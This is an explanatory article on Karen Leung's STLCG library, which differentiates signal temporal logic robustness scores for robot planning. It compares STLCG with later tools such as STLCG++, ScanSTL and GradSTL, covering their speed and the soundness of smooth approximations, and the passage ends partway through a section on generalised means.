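# Karen Leung's STLCG: computing gradients through signal temporal logic specifications

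## What is signal temporal logic, and why differentiate it?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how signals behave over time. A signal is a sequence of numbers sampled at successive moments, such as a robot's speed at each time step. Examples of rules are "the car stays more than two metres from the cyclist for the whole drive" and "the robot reaches its charger within sixty seconds". STLCG is a method and an open-source software library that turns such a rule into a computation graph (the "CG" in its name). The graph computes a score for how well a signal obeys the rule. It also computes the gradient of that score, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if each number in the signal changed slightly.

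Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone presented STLCG as a tool for robotics in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). Karen Leung was then a doctoral student at Stanford and now directs the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Laboratory at the University of Washington.

STLCG was motivated by the difficulty of using true-or-false rules in software that relies on gradients. Model predictive control, in which a robot re-plans a short stretch of its future motion at every step, often uses gradients, and so does the training of neural networks. A requirement like "stop at the stop sign before crossing" is either true or false of a given drive. It is false both for a car that rolled over the line at walking pace and for one that went through at full speed, so the result doesn't indicate which way an optimiser should adjust. STL helps because it provides a numerical score as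 well as a true-or-false result.

### Signals, predicates and operators

At each time step the system has a state x, which may hold several numbers (position, speed, heading). The smallest STL formula is a predicate, which compares a function of the state with a threshold, as in μ(x) > c. STLCG requires μ to be differentiable. "Less than" needs no separate definition, since μ(x) < c is the same as −μ(x) > −c.

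Operators build larger formulas from smaller ones. The logical operators "and", "or" and "not" apply at a single moment, while "always", "eventually" and "until" apply over a time interval [a, b]. The interval is measured from the moment of evaluation, so "eventually[0, 60]" evaluated 100 seconds into a drive covers seconds 100 to 160. The table lists each operator's true-or-false meaning and its robustness, a numerical score that the next part explains. φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and ρ stands for robustness.

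| Formula | Example | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ(x) > c | The robot is more than 0.5 m from the wall | μ(x) exceeds c now | μ(x) − c |
| not φ | The car is not in the bus lane | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | The car is in its lane and below 50 km/h | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | The drone is in holding zone 6 or zone 7 | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
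| always[a, b] φ | The car keeps two metres from the cyclist | φ is true at every step in the interval | the minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| eventually[a, b] φ | The robot reaches its charger within a minute | φ is true at some step in the interval | the maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | The robot moves slowly until it is clear of the shelf | ψ is true at some step in the interval, and φ at every step up to and including that one | for each step in the interval, the smaller of ρ(ψ) there and the lowest ρ(φ) so far; then the maximum of these |

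Definitions of "until" differ slightly. In STLCG, the robot must still be moving slowly at the step when it comes clear of the shelf, but some other authors don't require this.

A few operators can express complex requirements because formulas can be nested. Maler and Ničković, who introduced STL in 2004 for checking recorded or simulated signals, give the example of a quantity x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger fires, its absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The second requirement nests an "always" inside an "eventually", and both inside another "always".

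### Robustness

Robustness is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. For a predicate, robustness is the margin, so if a robot must stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle and is 3 metres away, the robustness is 2.5 metres.

The score for "φ and ψ" should be positive exactly when the scores of both parts are, and taking their minimum ensures this. An average wouldn't work, because scores of 5 and −1 average to 2 even though one part is violated. A product wouldn't either, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number. The minimum also fits the intuition that a combined requirement is only as safe as its weakest part. The rule for "or" then follows, because "φ or ψ" means the same as "not (not φ and not ψ)" and "not" flips the sign of a score. The score for "φ or ψ" is therefore −min(−ρ(φ), −ρ(ψ)), which is the maximum of the two scores.

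The temporal operators follow the same pattern. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017) describe them as "and" and "or" applied over time. "Always" is an "and" over the time steps, so it becomes a minimum, and "eventually" is an "or", so it becomes a maximum.

Suppose a robot measures distances of 3, 1 and 2 metres to an obstacle at three successive steps, under the rule "always farther than 0.5". The margins are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and

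ρ = min(2.5, 0.5, 1.5) = 0.5.

The robot obeys the rule with half a metre to spare, so errors smaller than that in the readings could not change the result. A score of exactly zero does not determine whether a formula is satisfied. A robot exactly at the threshold fails "farther than 0.5" and satisfies its negation, yet both formulas score 0.

For the until operator, suppose the rule is "slower than 0.2 until farther than 1", and the robot's speeds are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1 metres per second at distances of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 metres from a shelf. The speed margins are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, and the distance margins are −0.6, −0.1 and 0.3. Each step's score is the smaller of its distance margin and the worst speed margin so far, which gives −0.6, −0.1 and 0.05. The score for the whole rule is the largest of these, 0.05.

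That example also shows a weakness of the definition, because the minimum compared 0.3 metres with 0.05 metres per second as though they had the same units. If speed is measured in centimetres per second instead, the margin of 0.05 becomes 5, and the distance decides the score. Changing the units never changes whether the rule is satisfied, but it does change the size of the robustness and which part of the rule an optimiser will work on, so whoever writes the formula has to choose sensible scales.

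Scoring a nested formula requires the inner formula's score from every time step, not just the first. Take the same three distances and the rule "eventually, always farther than 1.5", which means that at some point the robot gets clear and stays clear. The margins are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the inner "always" scores −0.5 from the first step, −0.5 from the second and 0.5 from the third. This sequence is the inner formula's robustness trace, which is its robustness evaluated from each time step to the end of the signal. The "eventually" takes the maximum of the trace, 0.5, so the trajectory satisfies the rule, but only because of its last sample. Each layer of a formula computes its trace from the traces of the layer below, and STLCG and its successor differ mainly in whether they compute a trace one step at a time or all at once.

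### Computation graphs and backpropagation

A computation graph represents a calculation as linked elementary operations. For example, the graph for z = w(x + y) has two operations. With x = 1, y = 2 and w = 3, the first adds x and y to give 3, and the second multiplies that sum by w to give z = 9.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule to this graph from the output back to the inputs. At the multiplication, the derivative of z with respect to the sum is w, which is 3, and the derivative with respect to w is the sum, which is also 3. At the addition, the sum has derivative 1 with respect to both x and y, so the derivative of z with respect to each is 3 × 1 = 3. All three gradients are the same because w and the sum happen to be equal in this example. As a check, raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises z from 9 to 3 × 3.1 = 9.3, which is three times the change in x.

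Each operation in the graph supplies only its own local derivative, and the software multiplies these derivatives together. PyTorch and similar deep-learning libraries compute gradients this way for networks with millions of weights, but the method is not specific to neural networks. Robustness formulas consist of subtractions, sign changes, minima and maxima, all of which these libraries already include.

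For the obstacle example, the graph subtracts 0.5 from each distance and takes the minimum. In the backward pass, the middle distance gets a gradient of 1 and the other two get 0, because only the smallest distance determines the minimum. The threshold gets a gradient of −1, so requiring another 10 centimetres of clearance would reduce the margin by 10 centimetres. If the distances come from a model of how the robot responds to its motor commands, the chain rule also gives gradients for the commands, which a planner can use to change them. If a neural network produced the trajectory, the chain rule gives gradients for the network's weights. The same backward pass can therefore be used for planning, training and fitting thresholds to data.

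### Planning with temporal logic before STLCG

Linear temporal logic has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" operators as STL, but its basic statements are true or false at each discrete step. Someone first has to divide a robot's continuous world into such statements ("in the kitchen", "door open"), which discards the distance to the boundary between true and false. Raman and colleagues point out that, over sampled signals, STL is formally equivalent to linear temporal logic once one replaces times with step numbers and predicates with true-or-false variables. They still prefer STL, partly because a rule written in seconds does not depend on the sampling rate.

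Their own method, which they first presented in 2014, hands the rule to a mixed-integer solver, a program that searches over continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices together. For each predicate and each time step they add a variable z that can be only 0 or 1, with two constraints:

μ(x) ≤ Mz − ε and −μ(x) ≤ M(1 − z) − ε,

where M is a very large number and ε a very small one. If z is 0, the first constraint forces μ(x) below zero; if z is 1, the second forces it above. Further constraints express the logical operators. For an "or", z must be at least as large as the variable of each part and no larger than their sum. The great merit of this encoding is that any plan the solver returns really does satisfy the formula (on the model of the system, at the sampled times). The price is that predicates have to be linear, and that five predicates over 200 time steps already bring in 1,000 yes-or-no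 variables. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, so solving times can grow explosively with the size of the problem.

Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, in *Smooth Operator* (2017), went at the score directly. They worked in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and replaced each maximum by a smooth approximation,

(1/k) ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)),

with the matching formula for the minimum. The scaling parameter k controls the sharpness, and the error for a single maximum or minimum of m numbers never exceeds ln(m)/k. For the margins 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 the smooth minimum is about 0.09 at k = 1 and 0.499995 at k = 10, against a true value of 0.5. They then gave the smoothed score to sequential quadratic programming, a standard technique that solves a series of simpler quadratic problems, each approximating the original near the current best guess.

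Smoothing the score helped a good deal. In a building-heating problem with 100 random starting points, the solver never found a plan that satisfied the rule when it used the exact score. With the smoothed score, the same solver succeeded every time, and when set to maximise robustness it averaged 2.99 out of a possible 3. Pant and colleagues also compared their method with BluSTL, a tool that implements the mixed-integer method, on a problem where a point had to avoid one square and reach another. Over 200 time steps, their method took about 4 seconds on average to find a satisfying path, and BluSTL took about 54. When the task was to maximise robustness, BluSTL did not finish a single instance in 100 hours, even with 20 steps, while the smoothed method took around 3 seconds. Pant and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and used only one mixed-integer tool, so the results are weaker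 evidence of the best that approach can do. The smoothed score still has local optima, and they suggest trying several starting points.

In one of their experiments, with two quadrotors and a long list of air-traffic rules, they used MATLAB to estimate the gradient by finite differences rather than deriving it explicitly, and the optimisation took about half an hour. STLCG uses automatic differentiation, which computes the gradient without finite differences or a derivation by hand.

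### What Leung and colleagues wanted, and the papers that followed

Leung and colleagues object that the mixed-integer approach scales poorly and that the smoothed approach was "targeted at SQPs only" (sequential quadratic programs). They wanted a form of STL that would work with roboticists' existing gradient-based software with little change to either, and they describe STLCG as "lightweight and agnostic to the application". In practice, a user writes a formula in PyTorch and adds its robustness to the quantity the program already optimises. The user loses the mixed-integer method's guarantee, because the optimiser may violate the formula if doing so improves the other terms enough.

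*Backpropagation for Parametric STL* (Leung, Arechiga and Pavone, 2019) introduced a narrower form of the idea. It used computation graphs for parametric STL, in which some of a formula's thresholds or time bounds are left blank and estimated from data. Its case study was traffic weaving, with a view to testing self-driving cars. The general method went online in July 2020 as a paper for the Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics, whose 2020 edition took place in June 2021. An extended version appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in May 2023.

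*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to STLCG. Parv Kapoor of Carnegie Mellon University led the work, and Leung is the senior author. STLCG++ replaces the step-by-step computation of the robustness trace with masks, which are arrays that select the entries of a signal inside a time interval. It runs in PyTorch and in JAX, another library for automatic differentiation. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven publicly available Python toolboxes for STL. Five could score a signal but had no automatic differentiation, and the other two were STLCG and STLCG++.

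## How is a formula turned into a computation graph, and what does it cost?

STLCG builds the graph from the formula's grammar. One example is "eventually always (A and B)", where A is the predicate w ≥ 0.9 and B is the predicate x ≤ 1.0, for signals w and x. Here "eventually" acts on "always (A and B)", and "always" acts on "A and B". In the resulting parse tree, each operator is a node linked to the parts it acts on, with "eventually" at the root and the two predicates as leaves.

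Leung and colleagues then reverse the direction of every link. The signals now enter at A and B, and each node turns the robustness traces from the nodes below it into a trace of its own. With four made-up samples, the traces are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| x | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A (w − 0.9) | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B (1.0 − x) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
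| A and B | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| always (A and B) | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| eventually always (A and B) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robustness of the whole formula is the first entry of the last row, 0.1.

Temporal operators account for nearly all the computation, because an entry in their trace can depend on every later time step. Predicates and logical operators need little, since each entry of their trace depends on a single time step.

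### Recurrent evaluation

STLCG computes the trace of a temporal operator in one pass over the signal, from the last sample to the first. The operator's value at each step depends only on the current and later samples, so the pass has already processed the later samples when it reaches that step. Leung and colleagues took this structure from recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a "hidden state" that summarises the elements so far. STLCG updates the hidden state by taking a maximum for "eventually" or a minimum for "always", instead of using learned weights as a neural network does.

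If the interval covers the whole rest of the signal, the hidden state is one number, the largest (or smallest) value so far. A bounded interval needs more memory. Leung and colleagues give the example of "eventually within steps 1 to 3, s > 0" on the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. The hidden state holds three values. At each step STLCG outputs their maximum, drops the oldest value and adds the current sample:

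| Step | Hidden state | Output | Sample added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | |

In natural order the trace is 2, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1.

The hidden state at step 5 represents steps 6 to 8, which don't exist. STLCG fills them by repeating the last value, though a user can choose another value. With the default padding, a robot that enters the bay only at the last sample gets a positive score under "eventually, stay in the bay for five steps", because the repeated value makes it appear to stay there.

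To compute the until operator, STLCG repeats the "always" computation once for each possible end step. Each backward pass gives the lowest score of the first condition from every start step up to that end. STLCG takes the smaller of that score and the second condition's score at the end step, then keeps the highest result for each start across all end steps. In the earlier until example, the robot's speed margins are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, and its distance margins are −0.6, −0.1 and 0.3. Ending at the last step gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 for the three starts. Ending at the middle step gives −0.1 for the first two starts, and ending at the first step gives −0.6 for the first start. The highest values for the three starts, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, form the until trace.

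Leung and colleagues state a correctness theorem: for any STL formula and any signal, the graph outputs exactly the formula's robustness trace. It holds by construction, since each node carries out the robustness formula of its operator. (Near the end of a signal, "exactly" has to include the padding convention, and smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum give up exactness.)

According to the STLCG paper, evaluating "always" or "eventually" on a signal of T samples takes one pass, so the number of steps is O(T), meaning that it grows in proportion to T. With a bounded interval, each step also takes a maximum over the stored window, so the number of comparisons grows with the window's length too. "Until" has a complexity of at most O(T²), or O(TM) when its interval ends M steps ahead. A whole formula has a complexity of at most O(|𝒯|T²), where |𝒯| is the number of nodes in its parse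 tree.

### Masks in STLCG++

Each step of a recurrence needs the result of the one before. A graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of operations at once, but a chain of dependent steps leaves most of it idle. Kapoor and colleagues found that STLCG ran no faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor (CPU). Their replacement, STLCG++, computes all the entries of a trace together, using an idea from transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

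STLCG++ first pads the signal and copies it into every column of a matrix, one column per start step. It then applies a mask, which keeps the entries inside each start step's window and replaces the rest with a very large negative number. Last, it takes the maximum of each column. For "always" the filler is a large positive number and the last operation is a minimum. Here is the earlier example again, with dots for the masked entries:

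| Sample | Start 0 | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Start 4 | Start 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 0 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| step 1 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · |
| step 2 | 1 | 1 | · | · | · | · |
| step 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | · | · | · |
| step 4 | · | 3 | 3 | 3 | · | · |
| step 5 | · | · | 1 | 1 | 1 | · |
| padding | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| padding | · | · | · | · | 1 | 1 |
| padding | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |
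| **maximum** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Kapoor and colleagues use the signal 0, 1, …, 7 with the same interval. Padding with 7 gives the trace 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7. For padding with −100,000, they print a trace whose last three entries are all −100,000. Their own rule gives that value only for the last entry, because the windows for the two entries before it still contain the signal's final value, 7. The trace should be 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, −100,000.

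Masking uses a lot of memory. The matrix has about T² entries when the window grows with the signal. The until operator needs a third dimension for the possible end steps, which raises the count to about T³. For an until over a whole signal of 512 samples, each array has roughly 268 million entries and takes up over a gigabyte in single precision.

Kapoor and colleagues timed both methods on six formulas: an "always", an "eventually always", an "until", a visit to four regions in order, a visit followed by staying put, and visits to ten regions in any order. They ran signals of up to 512 steps in batches of eight. On a GPU, masking cut the computation time by about 95% in JAX and 85% in PyTorch. On a CPU, it cut the time by 54 to 88% in PyTorch. In JAX, it cut the time by 38 to 73% for five of the formulas, but the "until" formula took 822% longer. They suspect that the way JAX allocates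 memory caused the slowdown.

The speed-up of "more than 1000×" advertised on the project page applies only to scoring one short signal under many different time intervals. The shape of the masked matrix doesn't depend on the interval, so STLCG++ can process the intervals together, while STLCG processes them one by one. The size of the gain is unclear because the published numbers are inconsistent. Kapoor and colleagues report 1.87 milliseconds for 90,000 intervals, which is about 0.02 microseconds each, but they give the average as 20.78 microseconds and base the advertised speed-up on that figure.

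### Parallel scans in ScanSTL

In *ScanSTL*, Alcan (2026) aimed to compute in parallel without the large matrix. The method relies on the maximum being associative, which means the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect the result. A computer can take the maximum of neighbouring pairs all at once, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. A parallel scan organises these steps so that every position gets its running maximum. The total work and storage grow in proportion to T, but the number of sequential rounds grows only with log T, so doubling the signal's length adds a round or two.

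For a bounded window, ScanSTL cuts the signal into blocks as long as the window and computes running maxima inside each block, in both directions. Every window is either a whole block or the end of one block plus the start of the next. In the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 with blocks of three, the window 1, 1, 2 (steps 1 to 3, counting from 0) combines the end of the first block, whose maximum is 1, with the start of the second, whose maximum is 2, so the window's maximum is 2.

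Until is harder, because its score is not a plain maximum. Alcan adapted a construction that Mamouras and colleagues published in 2021 for monitoring signals as they arrive. It summarises each stretch of signal by a pair (A, c), where A is the lowest score of the first condition over the stretch and c is the until score of the stretch taken alone. Two neighbouring stretches, the earlier one on the left, combine as

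(A₁, c₁) ⊗ (A₂, c₂) = (min(A₁, A₂), max(c₁, min(A₁, c₂))).

The until succeeds over two consecutive stretches if it succeeds within the earlier one, or if the first condition holds throughout the earlier one and the until succeeds in the later one. The robot near the shelf has the pairs (0.1, −0.6), (0.05, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Combining the last two gives (0.05, 0.05), and combining the first with that result gives (0.05, 0.05) again, so the score is 0.05 as before. Starting with the first two gives (0.05, −0.1), and combining that with the third gives the same final result. Because the grouping doesn't change the result, the pairs can be combined with a parallel scan.

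Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, independently found part of the same saving. His PyTorch library, telos, handles linear temporal logic, which has no time intervals. It uses PyTorch's built-in running minimum for "always" and running maximum for "eventually". For "until", one running minimum per start time covers every stretch that begins there, so a T × T array is enough.

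Alcan compared ScanSTL with JAX versions of both older libraries. Some of the speed-ups, leaving out compilation time, were:

| Test | Compared with | Robustness | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine formulas, 32 samples, CPU | STLCG | 5.15× | 3.49× |
| Nine formulas, 32 samples, CPU | STLCG++ | 6.21× | 5.68× |
| Nine formulas, 512 samples, CPU | STLCG | 140× | 57.5× |
| Nine formulas, 512 samples, CPU | STLCG++ | 243× | 104× |
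| Until over the whole signal, 256 samples, CPU | STLCG++ | 2,869× | 13,694× |
| Until over the whole signal, 256 samples, GPU | STLCG++ | 19.7× | 108× |
| Until within steps 5 to 15, 512 samples, GPU | STLCG++ | 2.42× | 2.17× |

The nine-formula figures are geometric means, and the individual speed-ups vary widely. The largest gains come from the "until" operator. For two formulas made only of nested "always" and "eventually" operators, the speed-up over STLCG at 512 samples was between four and five times. On a GPU, masking was faster than ScanSTL for "always" and "eventually" over whole signals of 128 and 512 samples, and at 2,048 samples ScanSTL led by only about 20% in computing robustness. ScanSTL does have an advantage on long signals. It evaluated an "until" over more than two million samples in under 0.1 milliseconds on a GPU.

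The same numbers imply that on the CPU, STLCG++ took about 1.7 times as long as STLCG at 512 samples, whereas Kapoor and colleagues mostly found it faster on that hardware. Their figures are medians across signal lengths, including short ones, and only one of their six formulas contained an until operator. For long signals on a CPU, the newer of Leung's libraries may not be the faster one.

Alcan also tested the libraries on a planning task for a simulated robot dog. The dog has to stay within a metre of a person until the person is safe, visit two places in set time windows and return to its dock without entering a forbidden region. Each library was used to repair the same faulty plans. At 200 steps, ScanSTL took 5 milliseconds on average, STLCG++ 462 and STLCG 529. At 300 steps, STLCG++ failed to compile within two minutes. One of its arrays for the until operator would take up 259 megabytes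 at that length, compared with about 10 kilobytes for one of ScanSTL's scans. At 500 steps, ScanSTL took 7 milliseconds and STLCG 11 seconds. When the dog re-planned as it moved, with 100 milliseconds for each plan, ScanSTL could be used to plan 24 seconds ahead, STLCG++ 6 seconds and STLCG 3 seconds.

In ScanSTL, smoothed "always" and "eventually" remain linear in T, but smoothed "until" still needs work and memory that grow with T², because combining the "until" pairs depends on a property of the exact minimum and maximum that their smooth approximations lack. The re-planning test used this slower smoothed "until".

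Some planners also need second derivatives, which these timings don't cover. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothing that makes most derivatives exactly zero and skips the zeros. Its solves ran up to 27 times faster than solves that used a variant of Pant and colleagues' smoothing in standard software.

### Unevenly spaced samples and GradSTL

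STLCG, STLCG++ and ScanSTL assume evenly spaced samples, so an interval in seconds always corresponds to the same range of steps ahead. This fails if samples arrive at, for example, 0, 2.3, 3.9, 7.7, 9.1 and 11.4 seconds. "Between 5 and 10 seconds from now" then means three to four steps ahead at the first sample but two to three at the third, so no fixed window of steps is right for both.

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) handles this by shifting the interval at each new sample, subtracting the time elapsed since the previous sample from both ends. A sample counts when the shifted interval contains zero. For "eventually between 5 and 10 seconds, v > 20", the interval becomes [2.7, 7.7], then [1.1, 6.1], [−2.7, 2.3] and [−4.1, 0.9]. Only the last two contain zero, so only the samples at 7.7 and 9.1 seconds count. Their values, 15.3 and 14.2, are both below 20, so the formula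 is false. v reaches 28.2 at 11.4 seconds, but that is too late to count.

GradSTL also defines the until operator differently from STLCG when the interval starts later than the present. STLCG requires the first condition to hold from the present moment, while GradSTL requires it only from the start of the interval, so the same formula can be true in one library and false in the other.

Chevallier and colleagues wrote their definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs by computer. Isabelle generates OCaml code from them, and PyTorch calls that code for both the score and its derivative. Nobody translates the mathematics into a program by hand, which removes a common source of error. They proved two theorems:

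- **Soundness.** As the smoothing parameter γ shrinks to zero, a positive limit of the score implies that the formula is true, and a negative limit implies that it is false.
- **Derivative.** For any γ above zero, the derivative function gives the true derivative of the smoothed score.

The two theorems apply at different values of γ. An optimiser runs with γ above zero, where the derivative is right but the sign of the score is not guaranteed to show whether the formula is true. For example, if both parts of an "or" miss their thresholds by 0.1, the smoothed score at γ = 1 is about +0.59, although the formula is false.

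Soundness also concerns only the sign of GradSTL's score, and the size of the score can differ from ordinary robustness. To decide whether a sample counts, the formula compares the sample's margin with the time offset of the interval. Under "always, from now on", a 5-metre violation after three seconds contributes −3, because the formula takes the larger of −3 and −5. A violation at the first sample contributes 0, which the theorem doesn't cover. If no sample falls inside the interval, the published recursion makes "always" false, while the ordinary definition in the same paper makes it true.

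Chevallier and colleagues argue that the running time is proportional to the number of samples times the size of the formula, because every recursive call shortens either the signal or the formula. This shows that the recursion ends, but it doesn't limit the number of calls. An "always" inside an "eventually", for example, can start a new scan from every sample. The derivative function also computes the derivative for only one number in the signal per call, while backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single pass. They report no timings comparing their method with STLCG.

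Chevallier and colleagues' case study is a medical robot in a patient's room. Within 50 seconds it has to go from its dock to a cabinet, stay there for five seconds to collect medicine, stay at the bedside for five seconds to give it, and return. It must keep to a speed limit and avoid the desk, the chair and the bed. They started with a path of straight lines that ran through furniture and took 50 samples from it, more densely between the cabinet and the bed, where the risk of collision was highest. After 500 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, the path satisfied the rule. This single run in one room shows that uneven sampling works in practice, but it doesn't give a success rate. The rule also applies only at the sampled moments, so a path that satisfies it can still clip a corner between samples.

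## How well do the gradients steer a planned path?

Leung and colleagues tried STLCG as a planner on two small problems. In the first, a point robot travels from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) at a speed of at most 0.8. On the way it must stay in a red box for five time steps, stay in a green box for another five, and never enter a circle. The optimiser adjusts all the positions X and velocities U together to minimise

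‖Ez − D‖² + 0.3 J(ρ(X, φ)) + 0.3 J(ρ(U, θ)), where J(ρ) = max(0, 0.05 − ρ).

Here z is the list of all positions and velocities, φ is the task and θ is the speed limit. The equation Ez = D holds when the positions follow from the velocities and the path has the right end points. J falls to zero once the robustness reaches the margin of 0.05, so moving the path farther from the circle than that does not reduce J further. Even Ez = D is enforced only by a penalty, so the finished path may violate it slightly.

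The search started with a path that violates the task, a straight line between the end points. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.05 bent the line into a path that satisfies the task. The same settings worked for a second task, in which the robot had to stay in an orange box for five steps and keep out of the green box and the circle.

In the other problem, the robot starts at (−2, −2) and must visit region A, then stay in region B, while avoiding region C and keeping below 4 metres per second. This time the optimiser adjusts only the 79 velocities, one for each tenth of a second, and the program computes the positions from them, so the two always match. The objective rewards robustness for the task and the speed limit, but for region C it only penalises entry and doesn't reward extra distance. The initial path crossed C and ended in A. After 500 gradient steps of size 0.5, the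 path satisfied all the formulas.

These are single solved examples, which Leung and colleagues present as plots of the paths. They show that the gradients can repair a bad path, but Leung and colleagues report no success rates or repeated runs from different initial guesses. The initial guess does affect the result, since they note that in the first problem it determines which box the robot visits first.

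### Two formulas that ask for less than intended

The circle rule is "not always inside C" in the 2020 version of the paper and "always not inside C" in the 2023 version. Only the 2023 formula forbids entering the circle. Any path that starts outside the circle satisfies the 2020 formula, whatever it does afterwards. Suppose the margins for being inside C at three steps are −1, 0.3 and −0.8, so the robot is inside at the second step. "Always inside" scores the minimum, −1, so the 2020 formula scores +1 and is satisfied. Under the 2023 formula, the margins become 1, −0.3 and 0.8, and the minimum is −0.3, so the formula is violated.

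The formula for the second problem is also weaker than its description. It is "(eventually A) until (eventually always B)", and because the until may end at the first step, it requires only that the robot visits A at some time and is in B at the last step. A robot could go to B, then A, then back to B. The score is the smaller of the best margin for A and the final margin for B, the same as if "and" replaced "until". The formula "(not in B) until A" would enforce the order. Mistakes like these are easy to miss because the optimiser still returns a positive robustness.

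### Critical samples and smoothing

An exact minimum or maximum passes its whole gradient to one critical sample. Suppose a path has margins of −0.30, −0.29 and 0.4 under an "always". The first gradient step improves only the first sample. The second sample is then the worst, so the next step improves that one, and the optimiser alternates between them. In the first planning problem, where the positions are variables, each step on the rule's gradient moves a single waypoint, and only the motion penalty moves its neighbours. Similarly, an "and" passes gradient only to the worst part of a rule. One noisy sample can also determine the score.

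Leung and colleagues offer two smooth approximations of the maximum, with a scaling parameter β:

- softmax: Σ xᵢe^(βxᵢ) / Σ e^(βxᵢ)
- logsumexp, which Pant and colleagues also used: (1/β) ln Σ e^(βxᵢ)

The matching minimum is minus the maximum of the negated values. A small β spreads the gradient over many samples, so annealing starts with a small β and raises it during the optimisation. Only softmax becomes the mean when β is near zero, although Leung and colleagues write this of the approximation without limiting it to softmax. Logsumexp exceeds the mean of n values by about ln(n)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks.

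Softmax can also push samples in the wrong direction. For the values 3 and 0 with β = 1, it returns about 2.86, and its derivative with respect to the 0 is about −0.09. With an "eventually reach the goal" specification, the optimiser would therefore move the more distant sample slightly farther from the goal.

A third remedy is the integral operator, which replaces the minimum over a time window with a weighted sum of the margins, so every step in the window receives some gradient. Leung and colleagues used it for the box rules in the first problem and got smoother paths and velocities. But the integral operator is a weaker requirement than "always", so the smoother paths partly solve an easier problem. With equal weights, for example, margins of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1 have a positive sum even though the robot is outside the box at the third step.

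### When a positive score is wrong

A robustness score is sound if it is positive only when the formula is satisfied. Logsumexp is not sound as an approximation of a maximum, just as GradSTL's smoothed score was not for an "or". For the values −0.2 and −0.3 with β = 1, it returns about +0.44, so an optimiser would accept a path that never reaches its goal. Softmax returns about −0.25, which is slightly below the true maximum of −0.2 but has the right sign.

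For a minimum, softmax overestimates the true value and logsumexp underestimates it. With margins of −0.1 and 1, the true minimum is −0.1, but softmax gives about +0.17 and logsumexp gives about −0.39.

| Approximation | For a maximum ("or", "eventually") | For a minimum ("and", "always") |
|---|---|---|
| Logsumexp | too high, unsafe | too low, safe |
| Softmax | never too high, safe | never too low, unsafe |

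Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin paired logsumexp for minima with softmax for maxima, which gives a sound score, meaning one that is never too high, at any β. Negation can break this guarantee, because flipping the sign of a score that is too low makes it too high. Damera and colleagues avoid this by moving every negation down to the predicates before smoothing.

Kapoor and colleagues found a separate fault in the way STLCG uses softmax. When an interval runs to the end of the signal, recurrent evaluation takes the maximum again at every step, which changes the result for a softmax but not for an exact maximum. For the signal 1, 2, 3, whose true maximum is 3, a single softmax over all three values with β = 1 gives about 2.58. STLCG works backwards, combining 3 and 2 into about 2.73, then combining that with 1 to get about 2.47.

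Nesting the softmax also changes the gradients. If ten samples are equal, a single softmax gives each a tenth of the gradient. The nested version gives half to the first sample and 1/512 to the last, because STLCG softens that last sample again at every step of the backward pass. Logsumexp doesn't have this problem, since nesting leaves its result unchanged (about 3.41 for 1, 2, 3). STLCG++ also avoids it, because its masks let it apply one softmax to the whole window.

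### Generalised means and sparsemax

Subtracting the largest possible error, ln(m)/β for m values, makes the logsumexp maximum sound, but every sample still receives some of the gradient. If a robot briefly breaks a rule and then waits a long time just inside the limit, the many samples from the wait can receive most of the gradient, leaving little for the few that need fixing. Two papers from 2026 offer alternatives.

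Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a generalised mean. For margins y₁ to yₙ and a small positive constant c, their score for "and" or "always" is

√[(cⁿ + Π max(0, yᵢ)²)^(1/n)] − √[c + (1/n) Σ min(0, yᵢ)²].

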